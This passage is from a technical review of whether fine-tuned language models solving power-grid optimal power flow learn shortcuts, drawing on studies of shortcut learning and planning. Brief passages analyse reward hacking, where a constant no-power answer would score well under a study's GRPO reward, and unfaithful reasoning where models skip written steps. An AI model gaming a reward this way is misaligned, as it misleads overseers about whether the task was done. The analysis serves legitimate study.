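An angle difference of 0.05 radians sends $\sin(0.05)/0.05 \approx 1.00$ per unit, or 100 MW, along the line, so both buses balance. If a model returns the correct generator output and voltage magnitudes but an angle difference of 0.06 radians, its voltages imply a flow of about 120 MW. The generator produces only 100 MW and the load takes the same amount, so each bus is out of balance by about 20 MW, a fifth of the load.

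The squared error of that angle is 0.0001. The answer passes both voltage checks and the generator check but fails both balance checks, so its constraint-satisfaction score is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The sensitivity of the flow to the angle is

$$\frac{\partial P_{12}}{\partial \theta_{12}} = \frac{V_1 V_2}{X}\cos\theta_{12} \approx \frac{1}{X}$$

for voltages near 1 and small angles. With a reactance of 0.05, the line multiplies an angle error by 20 and a squared angle error by 400. A line with a reactance of 0.2 would multiply the error by only 5. Reactive power responds to voltage magnitudes in much the same way. If the model raised $V_1$ from 1.00 to 1.01, well inside any normal voltage limit, the reactive power leaving bus 1 would rise by about 20 megavars.

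### Larger grids and the pattern of errors

In a larger grid, each bus adds up the errors from all its lines. If $e_i$ is the angle error at bus $i$ and the other values are correct, the active mismatch has a size of approximately

$$\left|\Delta P_i\right| \approx \left|\sum_j \frac{e_i - e_j}{X_{ij}}\right|$$

with the sum running over the neighbors of bus $i$. Only differences between neighboring errors count. If a model made every angle in one region 0.1 radians too large, the squared error there would be 0.01, a hundred times that of the two-bus answer, but the flows inside the region would be correct. Only the lines leaving the region would carry the wrong power.

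Angle errors that vary independently from bus to bus cause the largest power mismatches for their size. If a bus has $k$ identical lines of reactance $X$ and these errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mismatch at that bus has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{k^2+k}/X$. With three lines of reactance 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.01$ radians, that is 69 MW.

This may help explain a result in the power-grid study, where removing the solved examples from the prompt increased the mean squared error in every case but raised the constraint score in five of six. A model's answer can be further from the reference but closer to balance if its errors move neighboring buses together. The published figures don't show whether that happened, and easy buses could also explain the result.

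### What the tolerance demands

A solution for the two-bus grid passes a balance check with tolerance $\varepsilon$ only if its angle difference is correct to within about $\varepsilon X$. A tolerance of 0.01 per unit, or 1 MW, allows an angle error of 0.0005 radians, which is a squared error of 0.00000025. A tolerance of 0.0001 per unit allows an angle error 100 times smaller.

Bernier and colleagues state neither their tolerance nor the units of their mean squared error. The units matter because a squared angle error is about 3,300 times larger in degrees than in radians. The lowest error they report for a fine-tuned model is 0.0008, for Qwen2.5 32B on 30 buses. If all of it came from the voltages, the typical error per value would be about 0.03. An error of 0.03 radians in an angle difference shifts the flow on the example line by nearly 60 MW, compared with about 1 MW for an error of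 0.03 degrees.

The angles seem more likely to be in radians than degrees. The sample answer for a small grid in the paper's appendix labels them as degrees, but the values span only about 0.15. If that were degrees, the grid's 138 MW generator output could flow only over a line with a reactance of about 0.002, far below the 0.05 used here. The balance errors could therefore easily have been as large as the loads. They could also have been much smaller, because the reported figure is the sum of the generator and voltage errors, which the paper does not separate.

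Rounding may be another problem, since the sample answer gives voltages to at most three decimal places. Rounding the magnitudes at two neighboring buses can change the difference between them by up to 0.001 per unit, which corresponds to 2 megavars on the example line. If the training answers for the larger grids had the same precision, an exact copy of the reference text could fail a tolerance of 0.01 at some buses. Scoring the written reference answers themselves would be the simplest check, but the study reports no such test.

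### When the average of two solutions is not a solution

Minimizing mean squared error also favors averages. If an input appears in the training data equally often with two different answers, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their midpoint. The midpoint may violate constraints that both answers satisfy. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the unit circle $x^2+y^2=1$, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not, because $x^2+y^2$ is 0.5 there.

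Power balance is also curved, because voltages multiply one another. The five-bus grid's two solutions set the first generator at 181 MW and 246 MW. A regression network trained on an even mix of the two would tend toward 213.5 MW and averaged voltages, which generally would not satisfy power balance. Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, that a network with one output per input cannot represent a problem with several optimal solutions.

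Averaging keeps values within simple limits. If two voltages lie between 0.94 and 1.06, so does their mean. A network that averages would therefore pass its limit checks and fail its balance checks, as the language models did. But many other errors produce the same pattern, including the constant answer that delivers no power.

OPFData has only one solution for each problem, so direct conflicts between answers are probably rare, though they could arise where the solver settled on different solutions for two nearly identical problems. Averaging more commonly happens when a network fails to tell different problems apart, and this can cause errors even without curvature. Suppose the two-bus load is sometimes 100 MW and sometimes 120 MW, with correct angle differences of 0.05 and 0.06. A network that ignores the load does best by predicting 0.055, which implies 110 MW and is wrong by 10 MW every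 time.

The argument applies directly to networks trained on squared error, but only by analogy to language models. The token loss rewards a model for learning how probable each answer is. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common answers, a well-trained model picks 1 or 0 for the first number with equal probability, then writes the second to match, so it never writes the average, 0.5. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a model of this type that samples complete numbers. A user who wants the mean or median has to compute it from many samples.

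The model can instead mix parts of different valid solutions. If it does not take its first number into account when it writes the second, it will produce (1, 1) or (0, 0) half the time. These pairs are invalid even though each number appears in a valid solution. In a grid answer, the voltage at each bus would look plausible, but the voltages together would not form a valid solution. A model that ignored the load could also sample an angle typical of a different load, much as the regression network predicts the average angle. Bernier and colleagues did not test for either error.

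### How other neural networks do on the same grids

Non-language networks also make predictions that are close to the correct solution but violate power balance. In *LUMINA*, Jin and colleagues trained a graph transformer, a network that operates on the grid's graph of buses and lines, to predict OPFData solutions. They used a plain squared-error loss and a million training samples for each grid. Their violation score combines power-balance residuals with line overloads and adjusts for the number of buses.

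| Buses | Solution error | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.075 |
| 57 | 0.0190 | 0.174 |
| 118 | 0.0133 | 0.689 |
| 500 | 0.0062 | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 15.6 |

From 118 to 500 buses, the solution error fell by half while the violation rose 22-fold. The two measures can also disagree on a single grid. In a separate comparison on 118 buses, two other graph networks, RGAT and HGT, were trained with the same loss. RGAT had a slightly lower solution error than HGT (0.0102 versus 0.0111) but about 12 times the violation (0.82 versus 0.069), so choosing by solution error would have favored the network with the larger violation.

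Training HGT with a loss that penalizes broken constraints lowered its violation further, to 0.012, while its solution error stayed at 0.0111. The figures for such losses warrant some caution, because six different training runs on the 57-bus grid have exactly the same reported violation, 0.0718, and the paper does not explain why. The results with plain squared error do not have this problem, and they are enough to show that a small error with a poor balance can be explained without a failure of reasoning.

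Other networks come far closer to balance. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) built a graph network that proposes a solution, then repeatedly calculates the power-balance residuals and feeds them back into the network to correct it. They compared it with HH-MPNN, an earlier network they class as purely regression-based. The comparison used the N-1 version of OPFData, with 270,000 training examples for each grid. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which introduced HH-MPNN, reports costs within 1% of the solver's.

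Puech and colleagues report average mismatches rather than pass rates, but an average limits the share of buses that can have large mismatches. If the average mismatch is 0.02 MVA, at most 2% of buses can have a mismatch of 1 MVA or more. The last column applies this reasoning to the published averages, using a tolerance of 1 MVA (0.01 per unit).

| Buses | Network | Mean active mismatch (MW) | Mean reactive mismatch (Mvar) | Buses within 1 MVA (calculated minimum) |
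|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | GENCO | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 99.8% |
| 14 | HH-MPNN | 0.0002 | 0.0270 | 97.2% |
| 30 | GENCO | 0.0011 | 0.0007 | 99.8% |
| 30 | HH-MPNN | 0.0131 | 0.0076 | 97.9% |
| 118 | GENCO | 0.0219 | 0.0051 | 97.2% |
| 118 | HH-MPNN | 0.0511 | 0.1990 | 74.9% |

The fine-tuned language models balanced between 2% and 4% of buses on the intact 30-bus grid. The comparison with GENCO is inexact because the tolerance used for the language models is unknown, but a strict tolerance would not explain the difference. Even at 0.01 MVA, a hundred times stricter, GENCO's averages imply that it balanced at least 82% of buses on the 30-bus grid.

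The LUMINA results show that fitting solutions one number at a time can leave large imbalances in any kind of network. But the GENCO and HH-MPNN results show that networks can learn these problems from the same dataset, precisely enough that they would pass most balance checks. The difficulty of the physics is therefore no excuse for near-zero balance rates on grids of 14 and 30 buses. HH-MPNN is the better comparison because, like the language models, it learned mainly by imitating solutions.

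The comparison still favors both networks because they receive the grid as a graph and output continuous values, while a language model has to recover the connections from a long text and write its answer in digits. GENCO also has some of the physics built in. It calculates reactive generation from the balance equations, so the reactive mismatch at generator buses is zero by design, and its training loss includes the residuals.

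A small mismatch on the grids a network was trained on is also weak evidence that it has learned the balance equations in general. Puech and colleagues trained a version of GENCO on the easier power-flow task for the 118-bus grid, where its mean mismatch was 0.0027 per unit. On a 57-bus grid that was not in its training data, the mismatch was 0.49 per unit, about as large as the average power at a bus. Newton-Raphson, which solves the equations from scratch for each grid, left a mismatch of about 0.000001.

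## What counts as a shortcut, and whether this gap is one

Bernier and colleagues write that their fine-tuning results confirm a "reasoning shortcut" known from earlier research. They mean that a model memorizes solution templates instead of learning reasoning that carries over to new problems. The power-grid result only partly fits the older, more exact definition of a shortcut in machine learning.

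### The original meaning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

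Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. The example of overfitting in this table is an addition to theirs.

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Systematically different data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" whenever a pixel is white |
| Overfitting | passes | fails | fails | store the label of each training picture |
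| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | go by location |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | go by shape |

A year earlier, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had found such rules in language models that judged whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, but the same rule wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could handle those with another crude rule.

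McCoy and colleagues wrote test sentences on which this rule and two narrower versions of it fail. Four models that had scored well on the ordinary test mostly got less than 10% of these sentences right, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding similar sentences to the training set reduced the problem.

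These models are long obsolete, but the experiment is still a good example of how to show that a model uses a shortcut. The researchers named a rule and predicted which cases it would get wrong, and the models scored far below chance on those cases. A model that merely couldn't do the task would have scored near chance.

In a model trained to reproduce reference answers, a shortcut is a decision rule that lowers the training loss without computing what the task requires. It therefore fails on inputs where the rule and the required computation give different answers.

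### Other failures that look similar

A model that has memorized its training problems can reproduce the solver's voltages for a load pattern it saw in training but fails on a new pattern for the same grid, whereas a shortcut works about equally well on both. Bernier and colleagues cite the larger errors in the N-1 scenarios, where a line is missing, as evidence that their models rely mainly on memorization. But a shortcut, or any other approximation fitted to intact grids, would also do worse in those scenarios. Comparing the models' errors on training problems and on new problems for the same grid would help separate these explanations, but the study reports no results on the training problems.

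Such results would also reveal underfitting, in which a model hasn't learned its training data. If a fine-tuned model gave the wrong voltages even for grids it had trained on, more training or a larger LoRA correction might fix the problem.

In an arithmetic error, the model follows the right procedure and miscalculates. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. Two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and six students have both. The class therefore has 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes and 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in all. A model that writes 6 × 2 = 10.41722 has made an arithmetic error. A model that writes 8 × 2 = 16 has hallucinated, because 8 appears nowhere in the problem. A grid model would hallucinate in this sense if it balanced a bus using a load that was not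 in the prompt.

Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when a model finds answers that score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Bernier and colleagues' GRPO reward gives 0.5 for valid JSON and up to 1 more for the share of constraints satisfied. On the 30-bus grid, the constant answer that delivers no power passes 40 of 66 checks, so it would score 1.11 out of 1.5. They don't report a model doing this. The same answer would do badly under supervised fine-tuning because its numbers differ from the solver's.

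A reader can often see which of these errors occurred in a worked mathematics problem. The fine-tuned grid models write only final values, so a wrong voltage looks the same whether the model miscalculated, guessed or copied a typical value.

### Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic AI

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, use "reasoning shortcut" for a different problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network identifies these concepts in the camera image, and a logical rule uses them to decide whether to stop. The training examples show only the correct decision, so a network can label every pedestrian as a red light and still get every training example right. This error becomes dangerous when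 someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

Their formal definition has two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^{*}(G \mid X)$$

The first condition requires the model to fit the training labels as well as any model of its type can, with $\mathcal{L}$ measuring the fit. The second condition requires the concepts $C$ that the model reads from an input $X$ to differ from the true concepts $G$.

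*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a later overview by some of the same researchers, shows how easily this happens. A model sees pictures of handwritten digits and learns only their sums. In one training example, a 4 and a 5 make 9. In the other, a 3 and a 2 make 5. A model that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 still gets both sums right. If the model reads each digit separately and can assign it any value from 0 to 9, 10 readings of the first pair and 6 of the second give the right sums, so 59 of the 60 combinations are shortcuts. Requiring the correct products as well would leave four combinations, because the digits in each pair could still be swapped.

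*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In the driving rule, for example, swapping pedestrians and red lights doesn't change any decision.

The power-grid case is nearly the reverse of a reasoning shortcut in a neuro-symbolic model. A model with such a shortcut gives the right labels and satisfies its constraints but gets the underlying concepts wrong, whereas the fine-tuned grid models violate the constraints in their outputs and have no named concepts to inspect. Penalizing power-balance violations is therefore an obvious thing to try with the grid models, but penalizing traffic violations would not help a driving model that already follows the rules using the wrong concepts.

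### The argument for a shortcut in the power-grid study

Bernier and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. Supervised fine-tuning improves the format of the answers and their mean squared error.
2. The share of satisfied constraints stays flat.
3. A model that reasoned through the power-flow equations would improve on all three measures.
4. The models therefore use a shortcut.

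The first premise fits the earlier *PowerGraph-LLM* study better than the 2026 experiment. In the 2026 experiment, the smaller models already followed the format on the smaller grids, and fine-tuning did not always improve either measure.

The second premise, that feasibility did not change, is true of the pooled score, but the balance rate rose more than tenfold on the 30-bus grid. It was still very low afterward, so "feasibility stayed near zero" is safer. The difference matters because a small rise could be the start of learning the physics, though it could also come from a few easy buses.

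The third premise is the weakest. A small error in a voltage angle can shift a large amount of power, so a model that applies the right equations but makes slight arithmetic errors could still fail nearly every balance check. Such a model would have a low mean squared error and a poor balance rate, which is the pattern that supposedly shows a shortcut. Bernier and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that testing a language model on optimal power flow without tools also tests its ability to calculate.

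A model that answers directly may also have too few layers to work out the solution. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that this number limits how many steps a model can carry out without writing them down. A fine-tuned grid model might therefore represent the balance equations correctly but be unable to solve them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because HH-MPNN, the regression network from the comparison on OPFData, came close to balance on the same grids without writing out any steps.

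HH-MPNN also shows that the third premise does not hold in reverse. The network learned mainly by imitating solutions, and nobody has shown that it reasons through the equations. So even if a language model had reached the same balance rate, that alone would not have proved that it reasoned.

The premise also assumes that reasoning and pattern matching are alternatives. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. Both groups usually answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns on the stove, but often went wrong when the soup was on the table, where it gets colder. People got 71% of the questions right. The model that best matched them, gemma-4-12b, got 61%, and its performance across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89.

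Studdiford and Lupyan then disrupted neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to a question's specific content did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. If so, an error that depends on a problem's content doesn't show that a system can't reason, because the system may have the right rule and fail to apply it. This objection applies less to power grids. A person would normally solve a grid problem with a fixed numerical procedure, and an operator needs the buses to balance however the answer was produced.

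Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not yet follow, because a classic shortcut succeeds on familiar data. McCoy's models did well on the ordinary test and failed only on sentences designed to break their rule. The grid models fail most balance checks even in the N scenarios, the kind of problem they trained on. Their rule therefore belongs with the non-solutions in the first row of the table above when judged by feasibility.

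The rule looks more like a shortcut when judged by the training loss. It gives numbers close to the solver's on intact grids and does worse when a component is missing. Even on familiar problems, a low loss does not guarantee a valid solution, because the loss measures how well tokens match, while the task requires power to balance at every bus. The rule is therefore a shortcut by the loss but not by the constraint score. McCoy and colleagues needed new sentences to expose theirs, but checking the power balance of ordinary test answers is enough to expose this one.

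Calling this gap a shortcut in this sense is reasonable, but the label explains little about what the models do. They may be copying typical values from the solved examples in the prompt. When untuned Llama saw such examples, it came numerically close to the solver on the 30-bus grid but balanced almost no buses, so a model can achieve a low error without solving the equations. Copying can't explain the zero-shot answers, though, because those prompts contain no solved examples. The fine-tuned models could still have been recalling typical values from training, or calculating badly. Pass rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, although researchers have designed tests that can do so for planning problems.

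### Earlier cases of form without substance

Fine-tuning had produced convincing form with weak content before. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

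That was imitation across all kinds of questions. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model on about 6,000 examples of a single task, answering Wikipedia-style factual questions, and its accuracy rose quickly toward ChatGPT's. The power-grid models were also trained on a single task, so this work supports the shortcut reading less than it first seems to. But grid problems require a new calculation each time, whereas factual questions mostly require recall.

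*LIMA* (2023) generalized the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes form into the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning then teaches it which formats to use with people. A small set of fine-tuning examples should therefore be enough, and the LIMA dataset had 1,000.

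Later work supported the part about format and cast doubt on the rest. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on different amounts of data. Formatting errors in mathematics leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. A model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples solved 14.7% of the test problems, compared with 46.5% for one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. But GPT-4o, judging the answers by their style, preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

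The mathematics examples broke each problem into smaller questions and answered them in turn, so the token loss rewarded the model for writing correct intermediate steps. The OPF examples contain only the solver's final values, so the same method may improve reasoning much less there.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the hypothesis a more precise form. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, and measures how much a pretrained model shortens that program. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes were enough to adapt a pretrained model to perform well. Under this version, fine-tuning can greatly improve accuracy as long as the model learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. It probably learned much less of what optimal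 power flow requires, since ordinary text contains few solved grids.

Misra and colleagues tested the division between form and substance by corrupting the training data. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on 361 versions of a set of school mathematics problems, varying the kind and amount of error in the worked solutions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy was 43.6% after training on clean solutions and averaged 13.8% after training on fully corrupted ones. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of the corruption.

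GRPO reached 69.3% after fine-tuning on only eight three-line examples with wrong sums, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on the clean solutions and 35.0% without any fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches form and that reinforcement learning finds the substance. Their results support this conclusion about what supervised fine-tuning must provide for GRPO. But before GRPO, errors in the worked solutions cut accuracy by about 30 points, so the content of the examples did affect what supervised fine-tuning taught.

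Form can also mislead language models when they judge other people's work. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSDOX*, asked six models to classify plans for biomedical measurements as valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. Experts labeled the 683 plans in the main test set. One plan put a 5-millimeter aluminum plate between a radar sensor and the person being measured, which blocks the signal. The rest of the plan described standard equipment and processing steps, and models missed the flaw. Liu and colleagues call this "scaffold bias", the tendency to mistake a complete procedure for a physically possible one.

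They tried four ways of prompting each model. The best combination of model and prompt scored 53.0 on macro-F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and weights the three labels equally. Calling every plan fatally flawed scored 23.7, and a keyword search tuned on the correct labels scored 43.0. Models fell furthest behind experts when the plan left the broken constraint implicit. The gap was 49.6 percentage points for the six most implicit constraints and 24.2 points for the six most explicit.

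The results fit scaffold bias but don't isolate it. Liu and colleagues examined 76 fatal flaws that the best combination missed. The model never mentioned the problem in 54% of these cases. In the other 46%, it noticed the problem but called it minor, which suggests poor judgment of severity as much as trust in a polished plan. A direct test would keep the flaw fixed and vary how complete the rest of the plan looked. The models also judged text without being fine-tuned for the task, so the study supports the general idea that form can mislead a model but provides little evidence about what a model learns from fine-tuning on solved grids.

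### Shortcuts during training

Some researchers have tried to catch shortcuts while they form. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look at gradients, which give the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. They propose that examples which teach a shortcut have two signs. Their gradients agree poorly with those from a validation set that the shortcut can't solve, and most of the push comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. A score combines the two:

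$$S = \alpha \max(0,\, \tau_A - A) + \beta \max(0,\, R - \tau_R)$$

Here $A$ is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the validation gradient, and $R$ is the answer's share of the total gradient size. With the paper's settings ($\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\tau_A = 0.3$, $\tau_R = 0.5$), an example with $A = 0.1$ and $R = 0.8$ has a score of $S = 0.5$. Training multiplies the example's influence by $e^{-3S}$, or about 0.22.

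Cao and colleagues tested their method on a very small model (3.2 million weights) and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether $a + b$ is at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed the rule "$a$ is at least 5" instead. Across the three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.8 for accuracy and 19.4 for robustness. Filtering the training data raised these scores to 74.7 and 54.6. Cao and colleagues report significant gains from their own method, but they planted the shortcuts themselves and had a validation set that exposed them.

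The method would need changes before it could help with the grid models. Their training answers contain no reasoning before the final values, so $R$ would be 1 for every example and couldn't be used to distinguish them. The validation gradient wouldn't help either if it came from the same token loss, which doesn't measure power balance. The method also removes the component of a gradient that lies along the validation gradient. When the two agree weakly but positively, this removes the part that would have helped.

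Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how small models learn to skip steps. Each training example was a calculation with one intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96 (the arithmetic wraps around at 97). The researchers replaced some numbers in the training data with random ones. They then changed the intermediate step a trained model had written and checked whether its final answer changed.

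When few training steps were corrupt, the answer changed to match the altered step, so the model was using what it had written. Above a certain level of corruption, the model ignored the step and worked out the answer directly from the original problem. That was sensible when the steps were unreliable, and it could still give the right answer, so a model that skips a written step may still do the calculation. The grid models write no steps, so this test can't be applied to their answers.

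With moderate corruption, the models first learned the format, then learned to calculate step by step, then used a mixture of approaches, and finally learned to skip the step. A model tested early in such a run would give well-formatted answers with poor arithmetic without having settled on any shortcut.

Fine-tuning can also replace a shortcut with the intended calculation. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo et al. in which models had to combine several facts while ignoring irrelevant ones. Before fine-tuning, the models guessed plausible answers, but after enough of it they looked up the intermediate facts in order. Other research in the survey found that this kind of ability can appear suddenly after a long period without visible progress, and that the data it requires can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Bernier and colleagues report results only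 from before and after fine-tuning, not from partway through or from longer runs, so their near-zero balance rates could mean either that training on solved grids never teaches power balance or that these models needed more of it.

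## Tests that tell a learned rule from a surface pattern or a calculation error

A model that copies typical voltages and a model that applies the power-flow equations with small arithmetic errors can both fail almost every balance check. A researcher can tell them apart by changing only one feature of the problem and seeing how the answers change. Many tests of this kind come from planning, where a model must find a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

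As with optimal power flow, a program can check whether a plan obeys the rules without comparing it to a reference answer. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes a domain, a set of rules that many problems share, and another gives the starting state and goal of one problem. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it can happen. In the Blocksworld domain, a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. It can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A plan is valid if every action meets its preconditions and the plan reaches the goal.

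### New domains, new names and a shorter format

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, on problems from ten domains paired with plans from a conventional planner. They generated 40,000 examples and kept a fifth for validation. After three passes through the training data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains. It wrote no valid plans for 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase.

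This test changes the rules but keeps the language and format. A model that had learned to plan from the rules in its prompt should still solve some problems in a new domain, while one that had learned a separate recipe for each domain should fail. The 0% success rate fits separate recipes, but the failed plans had correct syntax, gave each action the right kinds of object and rarely broke a precondition. Most looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

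The model had therefore learned more than the format of a plan, because otherwise it would have broken preconditions constantly. It lacked a way to choose, among the allowed actions, the ones that lead to the goal. However, Belcamino and colleagues give no counts for these failures, and looping makes it easy to stay within the rules, since an arm can pick up and put down the same block forever without breaking a precondition.

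They also trained three variants of the model. For the first, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and conditions with arbitrary labels such as a_0 and o_7. The labels changed from one example to the next, so the model could not learn a fixed meaning for them. The logic of each problem stayed the same, so a model that relies on the logic should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiar words should do worse.

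The second variant removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the plans, and a program put them back before checking. The actions and their order stayed the same. The first two variants used the changed form in both training and testing. The third variant started from a model trained on the compact format and added a reward for valid plans. The table gives the percentage of valid plans for each.

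| Domain | Standard | Renamed | Compact | Compact with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
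| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results by domain support a narrower claim than Belcamino and colleagues' conclusion that the model depends strongly on surface form. Maintenance accounts for 9.8 points of the 11.5-point drop after renaming. Across the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. Even that small drop could come from less training on renamed examples. The training data moved gradually from original to renamed examples, so the model was trained on only about half as many renamed examples as the standard model was on standard ones.

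Similarly, Blocksworld accounts for 8.6 of the 10.7 points lost with the compact format. Each result comes from a single training run, and the standard model's Blocksworld rate fell from 96% to 50% and then rose to 90% over its three passes. The 4% may therefore partly reflect when training stopped. Maintenance was much steadier in the standard runs (86%, 94% and 98%), so renaming probably caused the collapse there.

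Because the labels changed in every example, the model could not have reached 71.4% by remembering which words follow which. It could still have recognized each domain from its structure and applied a method specific to that domain, which would explain why it failed in unseen domains.

The third variant tests whether the model is tied to familiar domains because it learned by imitating reference plans. Belcamino and colleagues started with a model that had trained for one pass on compact plans, with 51.9% of its plans valid, and trained it further with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for an executable plan that missed the goal, and -0.1 for a plan that broke a precondition. Halfway through one pass of GRPO, 80.1% of the model's plans were valid, close to the best result from imitation. Its results on Rover and Briefcase did not improve. The reward applied only to problems from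 the ten familiar domains, so the model could still earn it with a recipe for each domain.

Fine-tuned models do not seem bound to fail in unseen domains. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports a loss of only about 5 to 8 percentage points on held-out domains. But the model in that paper directs specialized agents and does not write the plans itself.

Much larger models also handle new names better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested several models without fine-tuning on 360 new problems from eight domains, once with the original names and once with random strings. With random strings, the number of problems solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 20 to zero for the older GPT-4.1. The best conventional planner solved 234, and new names make no difference to it.

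Recognizing familiar domains does not explain why Gemini did so well despite the random names. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains, where it might have recalled known strategies, but its net loss was seven problems in those four and also seven in the four it never recognized. The 1.7-billion-weight model's near-total dependence on familiar domains may be due to its small size or to training on only ten domains.

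### What a model represents and what it uses

Researchers can also look for a rule inside the model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified delivery problem. The models that wrote only actions solved about 99% of new problems of the same kind.

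Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action and recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it read each one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the action was allowed. From the middle layers onward the probe was almost perfect, although the fine-tuning data contained only allowed actions. Other probes, trained to recover the state of the blocks, could detect whether the arm was empty but did poorly at predicting which block was on top of which, so the model seemed to represent only part of the state.

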